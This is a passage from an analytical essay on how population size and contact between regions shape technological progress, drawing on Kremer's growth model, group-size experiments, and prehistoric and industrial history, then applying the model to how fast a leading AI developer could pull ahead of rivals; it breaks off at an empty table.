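The estimate for the Old World also depends on the shape of the curve. A curve that adds 23 tools for each tenfold increase in population fits the ten Pacific societies about as well as one that multiplies the number of tools by 1.9. If the first curve is right, the Old World should have had only about five times as many tools as Tasmania. The data cannot show which curve to use for the Old World, because its population was almost 1,500 times that of Hawaii, the largest society in the sample.

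The size of Tasmania's toolkit is also disputed. Collard and colleagues reject Henrich's claim that mainlanders had hundreds of tools that Tasmanians lacked. By Oswalt's method, Tasmanians had 11 tools for getting food, with a total of 14 parts. The Tiwi had 10 tools with 16 parts, people on Groote Eylandt had 15 with 34, and the Arrernte of central Australia had 16 with 42. On this measure, Tasmanians were close to the low end of the other groups' range. However, these counts again leave out tools unrelated to food, and the Arrernte are the only mainlanders in the comparison.

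Tool counts also can't be converted into Kremer's technology level, which measures productivity. An ox-drawn plough and a digging stick each count as one tool, although a farmer can cultivate far more land with the plough. Applied to the population densities of 1500, Kremer's method implies that Old World technology was about 4 to 6.5 times as productive as Tasmania's, if the land was equally good.

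## Experiments that vary the size of a group

Experimenters can avoid the problems of comparing real societies by assigning people at random to groups of different sizes and giving every group the same task. Derex and Mesoudi count five such experiments, from four research teams, that support the idea that larger groups have an advantage, and they cite two that don't.

### Arrowheads and fishing nets

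In 2013 the evolutionary biologist Maxime Derex and colleagues divided 366 male students in Montpellier into groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16. The students watched demonstrations of how to draw a fairly simple virtual arrowhead and a harder virtual fishing net. They then played 15 rounds of a computer game, and in each round they chose one of the two tools to draw. The game scored each design by how much food it would catch. Between rounds, players learned how well the others in their group had done and could copy one of them.

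Most players began with tools worse than the ones in the demonstration. By the end, players in groups of 8 and 16 had matched or beaten the demonstrated tools, according to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*. Only these groups improved the arrowhead and kept the net up to standard. Groups of 16 did about as well as groups of 8, so Derex suggested that the benefit of size may taper off.

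Dwight Read, who had also criticised Henrich's account of Tasmania, reanalysed the data with Andersson in *Group size and cultural complexity* (Andersson and Read, 2014). They concluded that larger groups had done worse, because more of them had given up on nets than the behaviour of people in small groups would predict. Derex and three colleagues replied in *Derex et al. reply* (2014) that this prediction treated people as independent of their groups. They estimated that someone playing alone would have had an 80 percent chance of drawing the arrowhead in the last round. If everyone in a group of n people had the same chance, the probability that nobody drew a net would be 0.8ⁿ.

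| Group size | Number of groups | Groups with no nets in the last round | Observed share | Share predicted by 0.8ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 8 | 53% | 64% |
| 4 | 12 | 5 | 42% | 41% |
| 8 | 12 | 2 | 17% | 17% |
| 16 | 12 | 1 | 8% | 3% |

The reply gives the third column but not the second. The division into groups shown here accounts for all 366 players and closely reproduces the probabilities Derex published.

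The simple formula fits well, so the result can be explained without supposing that people in larger groups were more skilled or ambitious. A group of 16 was more likely to preserve the net because it had more people who might draw one. Individuals in larger groups did choose the net somewhat more often, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11). The result is good evidence that larger groups are better at preserving a difficult skill, but weaker evidence that they make each person more inventive.

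### Learning from one person or from several

In other experiments, participants pass a skill along a chain. Each one sees what the previous "generation" made, attempts the task and leaves the result for the next. In *Sociality influences cultural complexity* (2014), Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues gave each learner access to either one predecessor or five.

In the first experiment, beginners had to draw a symbol with complicated image-editing software. Over ten generations, learners with five predecessors improved steadily, while those with one did not improve. The second experiment began with experts trained to tie a difficult set of knots. Learners with one predecessor lost the skill faster than those with five. By the last generation of both experiments, all the participants with five predecessors were more skilled than those with one. The knot experiment is the closest laboratory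 equivalent of what Henrich thinks happened in Tasmania, because it started with a skill that people already had.

A learner with five predecessors could benefit by copying the best of them or by combining what several of them knew. Henrich's model relies on copying the best, and most of Muthukrishna and colleagues' participants did copy the most successful person. Kempe and Mesoudi (2014) tested combining knowledge with a jigsaw puzzle in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*. They divided 80 students into ten chains of four generations, half with one person per generation and half with three. Everyone had 12 minutes to assemble as much of a 100-piece puzzle as possible, starting from scratch and without a picture of the finished image. From the second generation on, they could look at the partly completed puzzles of the generation before.

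The number of pieces that people connected rose over the generations in the three-person chains (p = 0.01) but not in the single-person chains. The test statistics imply that the last generation of the three-person chains scored about 0.8 standard deviations higher than the first. The number of different pieces completed across all three puzzles also rose, which suggests that people drew on more than one predecessor. However, there were only five chains of each kind, and a jigsaw is ideal for combining knowledge because any correctly joined piece is useful to everyone.

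### Paper planes

Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen found in 2010 that people who saw three earlier paper planes did no better at making their own than people who saw one. This may be because combining two good plane designs can produce a bad one. But everyone also had the same total time to study the planes, so those who saw three had less time for each.

Fay and colleagues, including Caldwell, repeated the experiment with 543 students, who had 90 seconds to look at each earlier plane. Each person then had five minutes to fold a plane from a sheet of A4 paper and three throws from a chair. Only the longest throw counted. The chains ran for eight generations. For comparison, 31 people worked alone and built eight planes each.

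| Earlier planes each person saw | Participants | Chains | Change in flight distance, first to eighth generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only their own last plane | 31 | 31 | +1.38 m |
| One | 128 | 16 | +1.21 m |
| Two | 128 | 8 | +0.22 m |
| Four | 256 | 8 | −0.23 m |

The groups that saw two or four planes showed no statistically detectable improvement, even though their planes varied more and the best plane of the first generation flew further in larger groups.

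Fay and colleagues suspect that the extra planes overloaded people's memory. Working memory holds roughly four pieces of information, and a single plane takes up about three (its shape, how to fold it and how far it flew). To test this, one of the researchers rated 1,449 pairs of photographs for how closely each new plane resembled an earlier one, without knowing which condition the pair came from. People in every condition copied the better planes more closely, so they were still trying to learn from success. But the more planes they had seen, the less their own plane resembled any of them.

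Memory may be only part of the explanation. Planes in the larger groups also had more folds, which may mean people were mixing designs, and a more complicated plane is harder to copy. The experiment cannot separate these causes.

Derex and Mesoudi object that the participants had to study every plane for the same time, in random order, whereas in Henrich's model learners choose whom to copy. Fay and colleagues imposed this rule deliberately, to measure the effect of group size without that choice. The result shows that a larger group can be no help, or even a hindrance, when its members have no quick way to ignore poor examples, but it does not refute Henrich.

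The people working alone improved as much as the chains that saw one plane. Fay and colleagues advise caution about this result because each person working alone had eight attempts, and so more practice than anyone in a chain. *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (2015), by Derex and the anthropologist Robert Boyd, used a different task and found that people in groups made more complex objects than individuals working for the same amount of time.

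### Keeping different solutions alive

Being able to see who is doing best also causes a problem, because everyone may abandon the alternatives. *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) tested this with a game in which 144 students, in 24 groups of six, developed a remedy for a virtual virus. Players started with six ingredients and combined three at a time, which allowed 56 remedies. Two of these unlocked a new ingredient, one at the start of path A and the other at the start of path B. Each new ingredient made better remedies possible and led to the next one on the same path. After the third step, players could go further only by combining the third ingredients from both paths.

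In 12 groups, all six players saw one another's results after every trial. The other 12 groups were each split into three pairs, and for the first 36 of the 72 trials, players saw only their partner's results. After that, players took turns visiting another pair for three trials.

| | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the third ingredient on path A | 50% | 91.7% |
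| Reached the third ingredient on path B | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Reached both | 0% | 58.3% |

All seven groups that reached both ingredients combined them, and all seven were partly connected. If the pattern of contact had made no difference, the chance that all seven would be partly connected would have been about 1 in 440.

The fully connected groups were ahead at first. When someone found a better ingredient, other players adopted it within two trials almost 70 percent of the time. This soon put all six players on the same path, and starting the other one would have lowered their scores for a while. On average, these groups found their best remedy after only 35 trials and made no progress in the second half of the game. The separated pairs were slower, but they often took different paths and could combine their discoveries when they met.

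Splitting a group into pairs did not guarantee that the pairs would follow different paths. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all the pairs happened to take the same path. In the other two, the pairs started on different paths but converged after the visits began.

The advantage also depends on the task. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found in 2012 that better-connected groups did better at searching a map for the most rewarding location. Derex and Boyd point out that players in that game could jump from any location to any other, so a poor start did not trap them. In Derex and Boyd's own game, as in much of technology, each discovery depended on earlier ones.

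Their game also made copying easy, so nobody lost a useful ingredient through poor learning. *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) added that risk in a computer simulation. It represented technology as a tree in which each invention leads to two possible successors. Simulated people built on the most advanced item they knew, and they made copying errors more often with more complex items. A single large group preserved complex items but explored few branches, while many tiny groups explored more branches but lost what they found. For a population of a given size, technology advanced fastest when people lived in a moderate number of separate groups with occasional contact.

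### Splitting a population in two

*Greater than the sum of its parts*, which presents a model by Nicole Creanza, Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman, is much less favourable to division. In the model, the number of basic tools rises with the square of population and the number of combined tools with its fourth power. If a population splits into two isolated halves, each half ends up with a quarter as many basic tools as the original population and a sixteenth as many combined tools. Even if the halves have no tools in common, together they have at most half as many basic tools as before and an eighth as many combined tools. In one simulation, a population of 50 had about 40,000 tools, but two isolated populations of 25 had about 8,000.

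This seems to contradict the virus game, in which dividing people helped, but the results differ because the game and the simulation leave out different things. In the simulation, people never lose interest in one invention because another looks better, so a large group keeps exploring in every direction. The simulation also counts every combination of two major inventions as useful, which exaggerates the benefit of having all the inventions in one place. The game had no forgetting, so small groups were not harmed by being small. Real populations experience both effects, and the balance probably differs from one technology to another.

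Contact between the two halves makes up some of the loss. When someone moves from one population to the other, their inventions can combine with the local ones to produce a burst of new tools. If such moves are very rare, the number of tools gradually falls back, because the population is too small to keep them all. Frequent moves keep the number permanently higher, though still below that of a single undivided population. If some combinations also increase the food supply, population and contact both grow, which leads to more inventions and further growth.

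Creanza and colleagues did not try to fit these numbers to real societies, because the results depend heavily on the details of the model. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. The split simulation is still relevant to the isolated landmasses, because it suggests why two separate regions could fall far behind one region with the same total population.

### An hour in the laboratory and ten thousand years of isolation

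These experiments are much shorter than the long periods of isolation they are meant to shed light on. A chain of four jigsaw players took 48 minutes of puzzle-solving, and the virus game lasted a little over half an hour. The longest chains had ten generations, whereas 11,500 years of isolation is about 460 generations of 25 years.

The groups are also far too small to test the numbers in the historical argument directly. In Henrich's model, a skill that eight people can maintain but four cannot has a difficulty ratio, a/b, of about 2 to 2.7, compared with about 7.5 for a skill that 1,000 people start to lose. The fishing-net game therefore tested an easy skill among a few people, and applying its result to thousands of Tasmanians means assuming that the same formula holds at that scale.

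The choice of task matters at least as much. More examples helped with jigsaws and image editing but not with paper planes, and researchers could probably get either result by choosing the right task. *Using Experimental Research Designs to Explore the Scope of Cumulative Culture* recommends that experimenters vary the task to learn when each effect appears. That would help, but someone would still have to judge which of these tasks a real technology, such as canoe making, most resembles.

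*The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* notes that experiments can separate causal pathways more effectively than observation of real societies, though they are somewhat less realistic. Random assignment rules out better land or more useful animals as the reason larger groups did better. The experiments also remove the Malthusian feedback from technology to population, since a group of four that draws an excellent fishing net still has four members. They can therefore show that larger groups sometimes produce better technology, but not how strongly population and technology reinforce each other over centuries.

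### What group size suggests about λ for AI researchers

The experiments do not give a usable value for λ, the exponent on the number of researchers. In the paper-plane experiment, the improvement fell from 1.21 metres with one person per generation to 0.22 metres with two. Taken literally, this would imply a λ of about −2.5, which is implausible for a research laboratory.

These experiments are more useful for explaining why λ might be high or low. Suppose that each researcher has a 20 percent chance of solving a problem in a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is 36 percent with two researchers, 83 percent with eight and 97 percent with sixteen. Going from one researcher to two corresponds to a λ of about 0.85, but going from eight to sixteen corresponds to only 0.22, because the additional people mostly duplicate a success the group would have had anyway.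 If the sixteen worked on sixteen different problems of equal value, λ would be 1. Its value therefore depends on how many promising problems there are and how well the group divides them up.

All the participants in these experiments were people, who bring different training and habits to a problem. Copies of one AI system may be more inclined to try the same approach. If every copy made exactly the same attempt, extra copies would add nothing and λ would be zero. Sharing every result immediately could reduce the variety of approaches further, as it did in the virus game, by drawing all the copies towards whichever approach looks best early on. A developer could counter this by giving teams of AI systems different starting points and keeping the teams apart for a while before they compare results.

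Other findings apply less well to AI. An AI system can be copied exactly, so a developer does not need thousands of learners to keep a skill from disappearing, and the protection that larger groups gave the fishing net matters little. An AI system may also be able to compare many more designs at once than a student with four paper planes. Larger numbers would then help mainly with finding new ideas, and a shortage of different approaches could limit progress well before a shortage of AI researchers did.

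## Regions in contact: how copying changes the effect of size

Most populations in recorded history could copy one another, and copying weakens the link between a population's size and its technology. In Kremer's example, Belgium was richer than the more populous Zaire because it made better use of other countries' inventions.

Kremer concludes that if a larger population speeds up invention, the world as a whole may gain from larger families, but a single country's government can leave family size to its citizens and rely on other countries' inventions.

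### A two-region model with copying

A small extension of Kremer's research equation makes this more precise. Suppose a leading region has p₁ people and a smaller follower has p₂, and hold both numbers fixed for now. The leader relies on its own inventions, so its technology, A₁, grows at the rate

(dA₁/dt)/A₁ = g · p₁

The follower makes its own inventions and also copies the leader's. It copies more when it is further behind, because there is more to copy:

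(dA₂/dt)/A₂ = g · p₂ + δ · ln(A₁/A₂)

The logarithm measures the gap in proportional terms. It is 0 when the regions are level and 0.69 when the leader is twice as advanced. The new term, δ (delta), is the fraction of this log gap that copying closes each year. Writing G for the log gap and subtracting the second growth rate from the first gives

dG/dt = g(p₁ − p₂) − δG

Without copying, δ is zero and G rises by the same amount every year, so the ratio between the two technologies grows without limit. With copying, the last term increases as the gap widens, until it cancels out the leader's faster invention. The gap then settles at

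G* = g(p₁ − p₂)/δ

Dividing this by the leader's growth rate turns it into a delay, which is the number of years since the leader had the follower's present technology:

delay = G*/(g · p₁) = (1 − p₂/p₁)/δ

If copying closes a fraction δ of the log gap each year, the follower ends up less than 1/δ years behind, as long as it has some inventors, however few. At 1 percent a year, the delay is less than a century.

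In the following example, the two regions start with the same level of technology, the leader's technology grows by 0.1 percent a year, and the follower has a tenth of the leader's population.

| Log gap closed by copying each year | Leader's advantage after 10,000 years | Follower's delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8,100 times | 9,000 years and rising |
| 0.1% | 2.5 times | 900 years |
| 1% | 1.09 times | 90 years |

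Copying also makes a larger population less useful to the follower. Without copying, doubling the follower's population would make its technology 2.7 times as advanced after 10,000 years. If copying closes 1 percent of the gap a year, the same doubling improves its technology by only 1 percent.

How fast a country copies can then matter far more than its size. Suppose two small countries invent nothing and copy from a world whose technology grows by 2 percent a year. A country that closes 5 percent of the log gap a year settles 20 years behind, at about two-thirds of the leading level. One that closes only 1 percent a year settles 100 years behind, at about a seventh. Which of them has more people makes no difference. Belgium and Zaire may have differed in roughly this way.

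### Britain and Japan after the seas rose

Rising seas separated Britain and Japan from continents with far more people, but boats could still cross, so both were less isolated than Tasmania and more isolated than Belgium.

Kremer dates the flooding of Britain's land link to about 5500 BC and writes that Britain then fell behind the mainland. Immigrants brought farming around 4000 BC and metalworking around 2300 BC. *Diachronic reuse of Neolithic burial monuments by Bronze Age newcomers* (Vuković, Bernhardsson and colleagues, 2026) dates the separation slightly earlier, to about 8,000 years ago, and reports that farming reached the British Isles almost a thousand years later than the mainland. Researchers at the University of Warwick found that parts of Doggerland, the former land link now under the North Sea, were still above water about 7,000 years ago.

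The sea probably explains only part of the delay. Denmark's Jutland peninsula is joined to the mainland, yet farming began in Denmark more than a thousand years later than in central Europe, according to *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark*. *Amplitude of travelling front as inferred from 14C* reports that the spread of farming across Europe halted, then resumed nearly a thousand years later in southern Scandinavia, Britain and Ireland. Whatever stopped farmers on the mainland may therefore have delayed their arrival in Britain too.

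Technology in Britain caught up largely because people who already had it settled there, so "copying" is also a misleading word for much of what happened. The people who farmed there in the Neolithic got about three-quarters of their ancestry from earlier farmers and a quarter from hunter-gatherers. *From Land's End to the Levant* (Williams, Montesanto and colleagues, 2025) describes another large group of migrants who introduced copper and gold working around 2400 BC. *The return of the Beaker Folk?* puts the genetic turnover between about 2500 and 2000 BC at more than 90 percent. This still counts as diffusion, but it is weak evidence of how quickly the earlier inhabitants would have learned the same skills from their neighbours.

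Metalworkers in Britain then moved ahead of those on the mainland. Between about 2200 and 2100 BC, Britain became the first region in Europe to switch all its metalwork to bronze with about 10 percent tin. Scandinavia and central Europe followed by about 1800 BC, and southern Iberia, the Aegean and Egypt by about 1500 to 1300 BC. Cornwall and Devon had exceptionally rich tin deposits. By about 1300 BC, traders were carrying their tin more than 4,000 kilometres to the eastern Mediterranean, according to *Did British tin make the European Bronze Age?* (Antiquity, 2025). In the two-region model, a smaller follower can narrow the gap but never overtake the leader. Britain's early switch to bronze suggests that a real follower can overtake in a particular technology if it combines imported knowledge with a resource that others lack.

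Japan was isolated for longer. During the last ice age, the northern island of Hokkaido was joined to Asia, but the main island was only "nearly connected" to Korea, according to *Jomon genomics reveal cold adaptation in Upper Paleolithic hunter-gatherers of eastern Eurasia*. Kremer's statement that land once connected the islands to Asia therefore needs qualifying. So does his description of Japan's early inhabitants as very primitive. The Jomon people, who lived in Japan from about 16,000 to 3,000 years ago, mainly by hunting, fishing and gathering, made some of the oldest pottery in the world. Ishiya, Mizuno and colleagues (2026), in *High-coverage ancient genomes reveal divergent population histories and prehistoric starch-related genetic variation*, also mention evidence that they domesticated adzuki beans.

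Cooke, Mattiangeli and colleagues (2021), in *Ancient genomics reveals tripartite origins of Japanese populations*, use ancient DNA to estimate that the Jomon had an effective population of only about 1,000 for several thousand years. An effective population is the size of an idealised breeding population that would show the same genetic patterns, and it is usually much smaller than the actual number of people. Cooke and colleagues also found that the Jomon were almost completely isolated from the rest of Asia for thousands of years. But there was probably some contact. Ishiya and colleagues identify Jomon-related ancestry in an ancient person from Korea, and *Japan considered from the hypothesis of farmer/language spread* questions the assumption that the Jomon were genetically isolated throughout.

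The Jomon give mixed support to the idea that small isolated populations advance slowly. They were among the first people to make pottery. But it appeared soon after their ancestors separated from people on the continent, so they may have brought some of the knowledge with them. Over the next 13,000 years they developed neither rice farming nor metalworking.

Migrants from Korea brought rice farming to northern Kyushu, in south-western Japan. *Bayesian analyses of direct radiocarbon dates reveal geographic variations* (Crema, Stevens and Shoda, 2022) estimates that it probably arrived between 1176 and 845 BC. Metalworking followed, but the date of the first iron is uncertain. *A Comment on the Yayoi Period Dating Controversy* (Shōda, 2007) points out that one important piece of evidence for the traditional date was an iron fragment no more than about three centimetres long, from a dwelling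 that later features overlapped.

Rice then spread through Japan at an average of about 1.4 kilometres a year, slightly faster than farming had spread across Europe. The speed varied from less than 1 kilometre a year in Kyushu to as much as 4 around present-day Osaka and Kyoto. Rice probably reached most of the region around present-day Tokyo between 471 and 124 BC, several centuries after it reached Kyushu. This delay conflicts with Kremer's assumption that an invention reaches everyone in a region at once.

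### Why industry began in Britain and not in China

In Kremer's figures, China had 330 million people in 1800 and Europe had 180 million. Great Britain had about 10.5 million at its first census in 1801. If technology depended only on the number of local inventors, the steam engine and the cotton mill should have appeared in China rather than Britain.

Population better explains China's lead in 1100, when it had 2.4 times as many people as Europe and was ahead in printing, gunpowder and iron production. But China still had 1.8 times as many people in 1800, when Europe had moved ahead, so population alone cannot explain why Europe overtook it. Useful inventions per person must have risen in Europe relative to China.

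The size of the change depends on whose inventors we count. To match China's total with only its own people, Britain would have needed about 31 times as many inventions per person as China. Europe as a whole would have needed 1.8 times as many.

There are good reasons to treat Europe as a single population. The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that scholars across the continent formed a single market for ideas, exchanging letters and books and criticising one another's work. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 used atmospheric pressure, which Evangelista Torricelli in Italy and Otto von Guericke in Germany had demonstrated decades earlier, although historians disagree about how much Newcomen knew of their experiments. On this account, size still matters, but the relevant population is everyone who shares the knowledge. This does not explain why Britain industrialised before France,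 which had more people and access to the same science.

Some economists emphasise British institutions. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that the political settlement after the revolution of 1688 made it harder for English monarchs to seize wealth or default on their debts, which made long-term investment safer. In Kremer's equation, this would raise g, each person's research output, and an extra person would still add to the total. But the Dutch also had secure property and a well-developed financial system, and they industrialised later than Britain, so good institutions were not enough, though they may have been necessary.

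The economic historian Robert Allen puts more weight on incentives. British wages were high and coal was cheap, so it paid to develop machines that used fuel to save labour. The same machines would often have lost money elsewhere. Kenneth Pomeranz makes a related argument about China, whose richest region, the lower Yangtze, was far from the country's main coal deposits. He also argues that Europe's American colonies relieved its shortage of land. Allen's explanation gives less support to the scale effect, because a larger population can keep wages low, making labour-saving inventions less profitable.

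Another explanation is competition between states. Europe had many rival governments, so an inventor or thinker whom one ruler rejected could seek support from another. In China, a decision by one court could affect the whole empire, as when the Ming dynasty ended its great ocean voyages in the 1430s. The virus experiment by Derex and Boyd is consistent with this explanation, since partly separated groups kept a wider range of approaches than fully connected ones. If this is right, how a population is divided can matter as much as its size. However, India was also divided among rival states for long periods and did not industrialise first.

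Kremer suggests that the Industrial Revolution could fit his model if social and economic changes raised g, or if φ was high for a time, as he also suggests for the invention of farming in the Americas. Neither explanation predicts where industry would begin.

The example of China is strong evidence against using population to predict which of two connected regions will lead, but much weaker evidence against the scale effect itself. Institutions or incentives can outweigh a twofold difference in population, but not one as large as that between the Old World and Tasmania. Europe's progress also drew on Chinese inventions that had spread west, such as paper and gunpowder.

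### A possible benefit of isolation

The argument about competition implies that some separation can be useful. Ashraf, Galor and Özak (2009), in *Isolation and Development*, tested this in the Old World, leaving out sub-Saharan Africa. For each country, they calculated the average time it would take to travel by the fastest route without ships between the capital and every square kilometre of land in the Old World. Georgia, in the Caucasus, was the least isolated at 5.5 weeks, and Malaysia was the most isolated at 12.1 weeks. China's average was 7.5 weeks.

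Ashraf and colleagues found that more isolated countries tended to be more densely populated in 1500. Each extra week of travel went with 38 percent higher population density, after allowing for farmland, latitude, how long ago farming began and several other factors. In a similar calculation, each extra week went with 39 percent higher income per person in 2000. They suggest that isolated societies had to invent more for themselves and faced less danger from raiders, and that this created a lasting culture of innovation.

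Density is a reasonable measure of technology for the earlier period. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, found that between the years 1 and 1500, better technology led to denser populations but had no detectable effect on income per person. This is the Malthusian feedback that Kremer assumes.

The benefit of isolation need not contradict Kremer, because the study compares countries on one connected landmass rather than populations that had no contact. "Isolated" here means remote from most of that landmass. Ashraf and colleagues also measured each country's distance from the nearest centre of technology, using city size to identify the centres. In 1500 these included London, Cairo and Peking. Countries further from a centre had lower population densities, as the copying model would predict. In that model's terms, remoteness may have raised a country's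 own inventiveness, g, while distance from a centre may have reduced δ. Preliminary results also suggested that the benefit of isolation shrinks as isolation increases, so the best level may lie somewhere between full contact and none.

There are reasons to doubt this interpretation. The index leaves out travel by boat, so Malaysia counts as the most isolated country even though Malacca was one of Asia's busiest ports in 1500. The least isolated places are near the middle of the landmass, where much of the land is steppe or desert, and the controls for farmland and latitude may not account for every advantage of the wetter edges. Neighbouring countries also have similar scores, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases would.

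The result for modern incomes looks especially fragile because two of the same economists later reached a different conclusion. In *Cultural Diversity, Geographical Isolation, and the Origin of the Wealth of Nations*, Ashraf and Galor (2011) found that isolation before modern transport had helped countries in the farming era but lowered their income per person during industrialisation.

### What a delay is worth when growth speeds up

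Japan's growth after the Second World War is a modern example of copying on a large scale. The economist Angus Maddison estimated that Japan's income per person rose from about 20 percent of the American level in 1950 to about 68 percent in 1973. If copying alone had produced this, it would have closed about 6 percent of the log gap a year, which implies a maximum delay of about 16 years. The true rate for technology was probably lower, because Japan was also rebuilding and adding to its factories, roads and housing. South Korea and Taiwan later caught up in a similar way. Many other poor countries did not, although the same foreign inventions existed for them to copy.

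A follower can stay the same number of years behind a leader while the technology gap between them widens. In the earlier example, the follower was 90 years behind a leader whose technology grew by 0.1 percent a year, so the leader was only 9 percent more advanced. Suppose a new way of doing research multiplies g by twenty in both regions, while copying still closes 1 percent of the log gap each year. The leader's technology now grows by 2 percent a year. The follower's delay eventually returns to 90 years, but the leader ends up about six times as advanced as the follower. Part of the gap that opened between industrial countries and the rest of the world in the nineteenth century could have arisen this way, even if copying had not slowed.

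For a leader growing at a steady rate r, with the delay in years, its advantage is

A₁/A₂ = (1 + r)^delay

The delays between leading AI developers are usually months long, so the size of a leader's advantage depends heavily on r, the growth rate of technology. A six-month delay puts the leader's technology 1 percent ahead when technology grows by 2 percent a year. The leader is 41 percent ahead when technology doubles every year, and has about 3.2 times the follower's level when it grows tenfold every year.

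These figures are based on a constant delay. Faster progress could shorten the delay if the new technology makes copying easier, or lengthen it if the leader has more reason to keep its methods secret.

Under hyperbolic growth, copying at a fixed rate cannot stop the ratio between the leader's technology and the follower's from growing without limit. The leader's growth rate keeps rising, so the gap at which copying would balance it rises too. The follower is still less than 1/δ years behind, but the leader makes more progress in each of those years than in the one before.

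## From isolated regions to an AI leader: when a larger research workforce pulls away

Whether a leading AI developer could grow hyperbolically depends on how much improvements in AI speed up further AI research. The developer could pull away as the larger landmasses did only if more researchers produce faster progress and better technology supplies more researchers. It must also start with better technology or more computers than its rivals, and they must be unable to copy what it learns. Even then, its lead keeps growing only if the feedback between technology and the number of researchers is strong enough.

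### A comparison from 2013

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated online whether an AI system could improve itself very quickly. One question was whether the gains would stay inside a single project or spread through the economy.

Yudkowsky returned to this in 2013 in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report on how much an AI system gains by using its abilities to improve itself. He asked why the leading country is not vastly ahead of the next one, since its lead should keep growing if knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire. He answered that knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was growing by about 8 percent a year and Australia's by about 3 percent, because China could easily import what others had already worked out.

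A reader of the report replied that some civilisations had exchanged little information and had ended up with very different levels of technology. The reader said that pre-Columbian America and sub-Saharan Africa had been far behind Europe, while China, also fairly isolated from Europe, had been ahead at some times and behind at others. Two of these three examples are doubtful, because trade and crops crossed the Sahara and China fell behind Europe despite having more people. The reply also gives no way to tell how strong the feedback must be.

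### How strong the feedback must be

Kremer's general research equation can answer that. With L, the number of researchers, in place of population, it is

dA/dt = g · L^λ · A^φ

Suppose that the number of researchers depends on technology:

L = m · A^s

The exponent s measures how much technology enlarges the workforce. At s = 1, doubling technology doubles the number of researchers, and at s = 0 it adds none. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

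dA/dt = c · A^θ, where θ = φ + λs and c = g · m^λ

Technology speeds up its own progress both directly, through φ, and by supplying more researchers, through λs. The constant c covers everything else, including the size of the base, which is land for a farming population and computers for an AI developer.

When θ is not 1, the solution is

A(t)^(1−θ) = A₀^(1−θ) + (1−θ) · c · t

where A₀ is the starting level. When θ is 1, technology grows exponentially at the rate c.

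Suppose two developers exchange nothing and both have c = 1, but one starts with technology twice as good as the other's. After one unit of time, their positions are as follows:

| θ | Leader (starts at 2) | Follower (starts at 1) | Ratio after one time unit | Ratio later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.7 | 2.25 | 1.6 | Falls towards 1 |
| 1 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2 | Stays at 2 |
| 1.5 | 23.3 | 4 | 5.8 | Grows without limit |

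At θ = 1.5, the formula gives the leader infinite technology after 1.41 time units, when the follower has reached only 11.7.

The follower never closes the time gap, even at θ = 0.5. With the same c, both developers pass through the same stages, and the follower reaches each one a fixed time after the leader. That delay is 0.83 time units at θ = 0.5 and 0.59 at θ = 1.5. The ratio between their levels shrinks or grows depending on how much the leader improves during the delay.

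A larger base matters more than a head start. Suppose the two developers begin with equal technology, but one has twice the other's c. At θ = 0.5, the advantage of the developer with the larger base grows, then levels off at 4 to 1. At θ = 1, the advantage is 2.7 to 1 after one time unit, 7.4 to 1 after two, and keeps growing. At θ = 1.5, that developer's technology becomes infinite after one time unit, when the other's has only quadrupled. Likewise, people on the isolated landmasses probably began with similar tools but had very different amounts of land.

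### The feedback in early history and after 1880

In a Malthusian economy, population rises with technology to the power 1/(1−α), so s is 3 when α is 2/3. Kremer's simple model gives θ = 1 + 1 × 3 = 4. The more general version, with φ = 2/5 and λ = 6/5, also gives 4.

The two agree because Kremer chose the values in both to make population grow at a rate proportional to its size. If the growth rate is instead proportional to population raised to the power b, then θ = 1 + 3b. Roodman's estimate of b, 0.55, from the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, gives a θ of about 2.65 if output rose in line with population. Garfinkel could not distinguish b from 0 before about 1750, which would give θ = 1. The population record is therefore not enough to show that θ was above 1 before industrialization, let alone that it was 4.

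In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) dates the demographic transition, which ended the old feedback, to around 1880. Since about 1900, income per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant 2 percent a year. Davidson argues that if AI could replace human labour in both production and research, extra output could pay for more AI systems, which would restore the feedback. Davidson concludes that growth in world output of more than 30 percent a year is plausible by 2100 but far from certain.

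### More researchers without feedback

When better technology adds no researchers, s is 0 and θ equals φ. If φ is below 1 and one region always has R times as many researchers as another, the ratio of their technologies settles at

R^(λ/(1−φ))

The larger region gets ahead, but it also reaches harder problems sooner. Eventually its extra researchers only make up for the extra difficulty, so the gap lasts but stops widening.

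The exponent λ/(1−φ) is the return to research. When growth is steady, it equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of the research workforce, so economists can estimate it without knowing λ and φ separately. With Kremer's values it is 2, so doubling the number of researchers eventually makes technology four times as good.

More recent estimates are much lower. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) cites a figure of about one-third for the whole economy, from a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, twice as many researchers produce a lasting advantage of only 26 percent, and ten times as many produce technology about 2.2 times as good. Kremer had used population in place of research effort, but Bloom and colleagues measured research effort itself, which had grown much faster.

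The return to research also gives a simpler test for the feedback. If φ is below 1, θ exceeds 1 whenever

s × return to research > 1

With a Malthusian s of 3, a return of one-third would put the landmasses at θ = 1. They would still have diverged, because they had different amounts of land, but the ratio between them would have grown at a steady rate instead of an accelerating one. Kremer's account of history therefore depends on a return to research well above what Bloom and colleagues found for the modern economy.

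### Better software on the same computers

If better software halves the computing power that an AI researcher needs, a developer can run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers. This makes s equal to 1, so the developer's progress speeds up without limit only if the return to research is above 1.

The estimates that Trammell and Korinek collect fall on both sides of that line. The last column shows θ if s = 1 and λ = 1.

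| Field | Return to research | θ |
|---|---|---|
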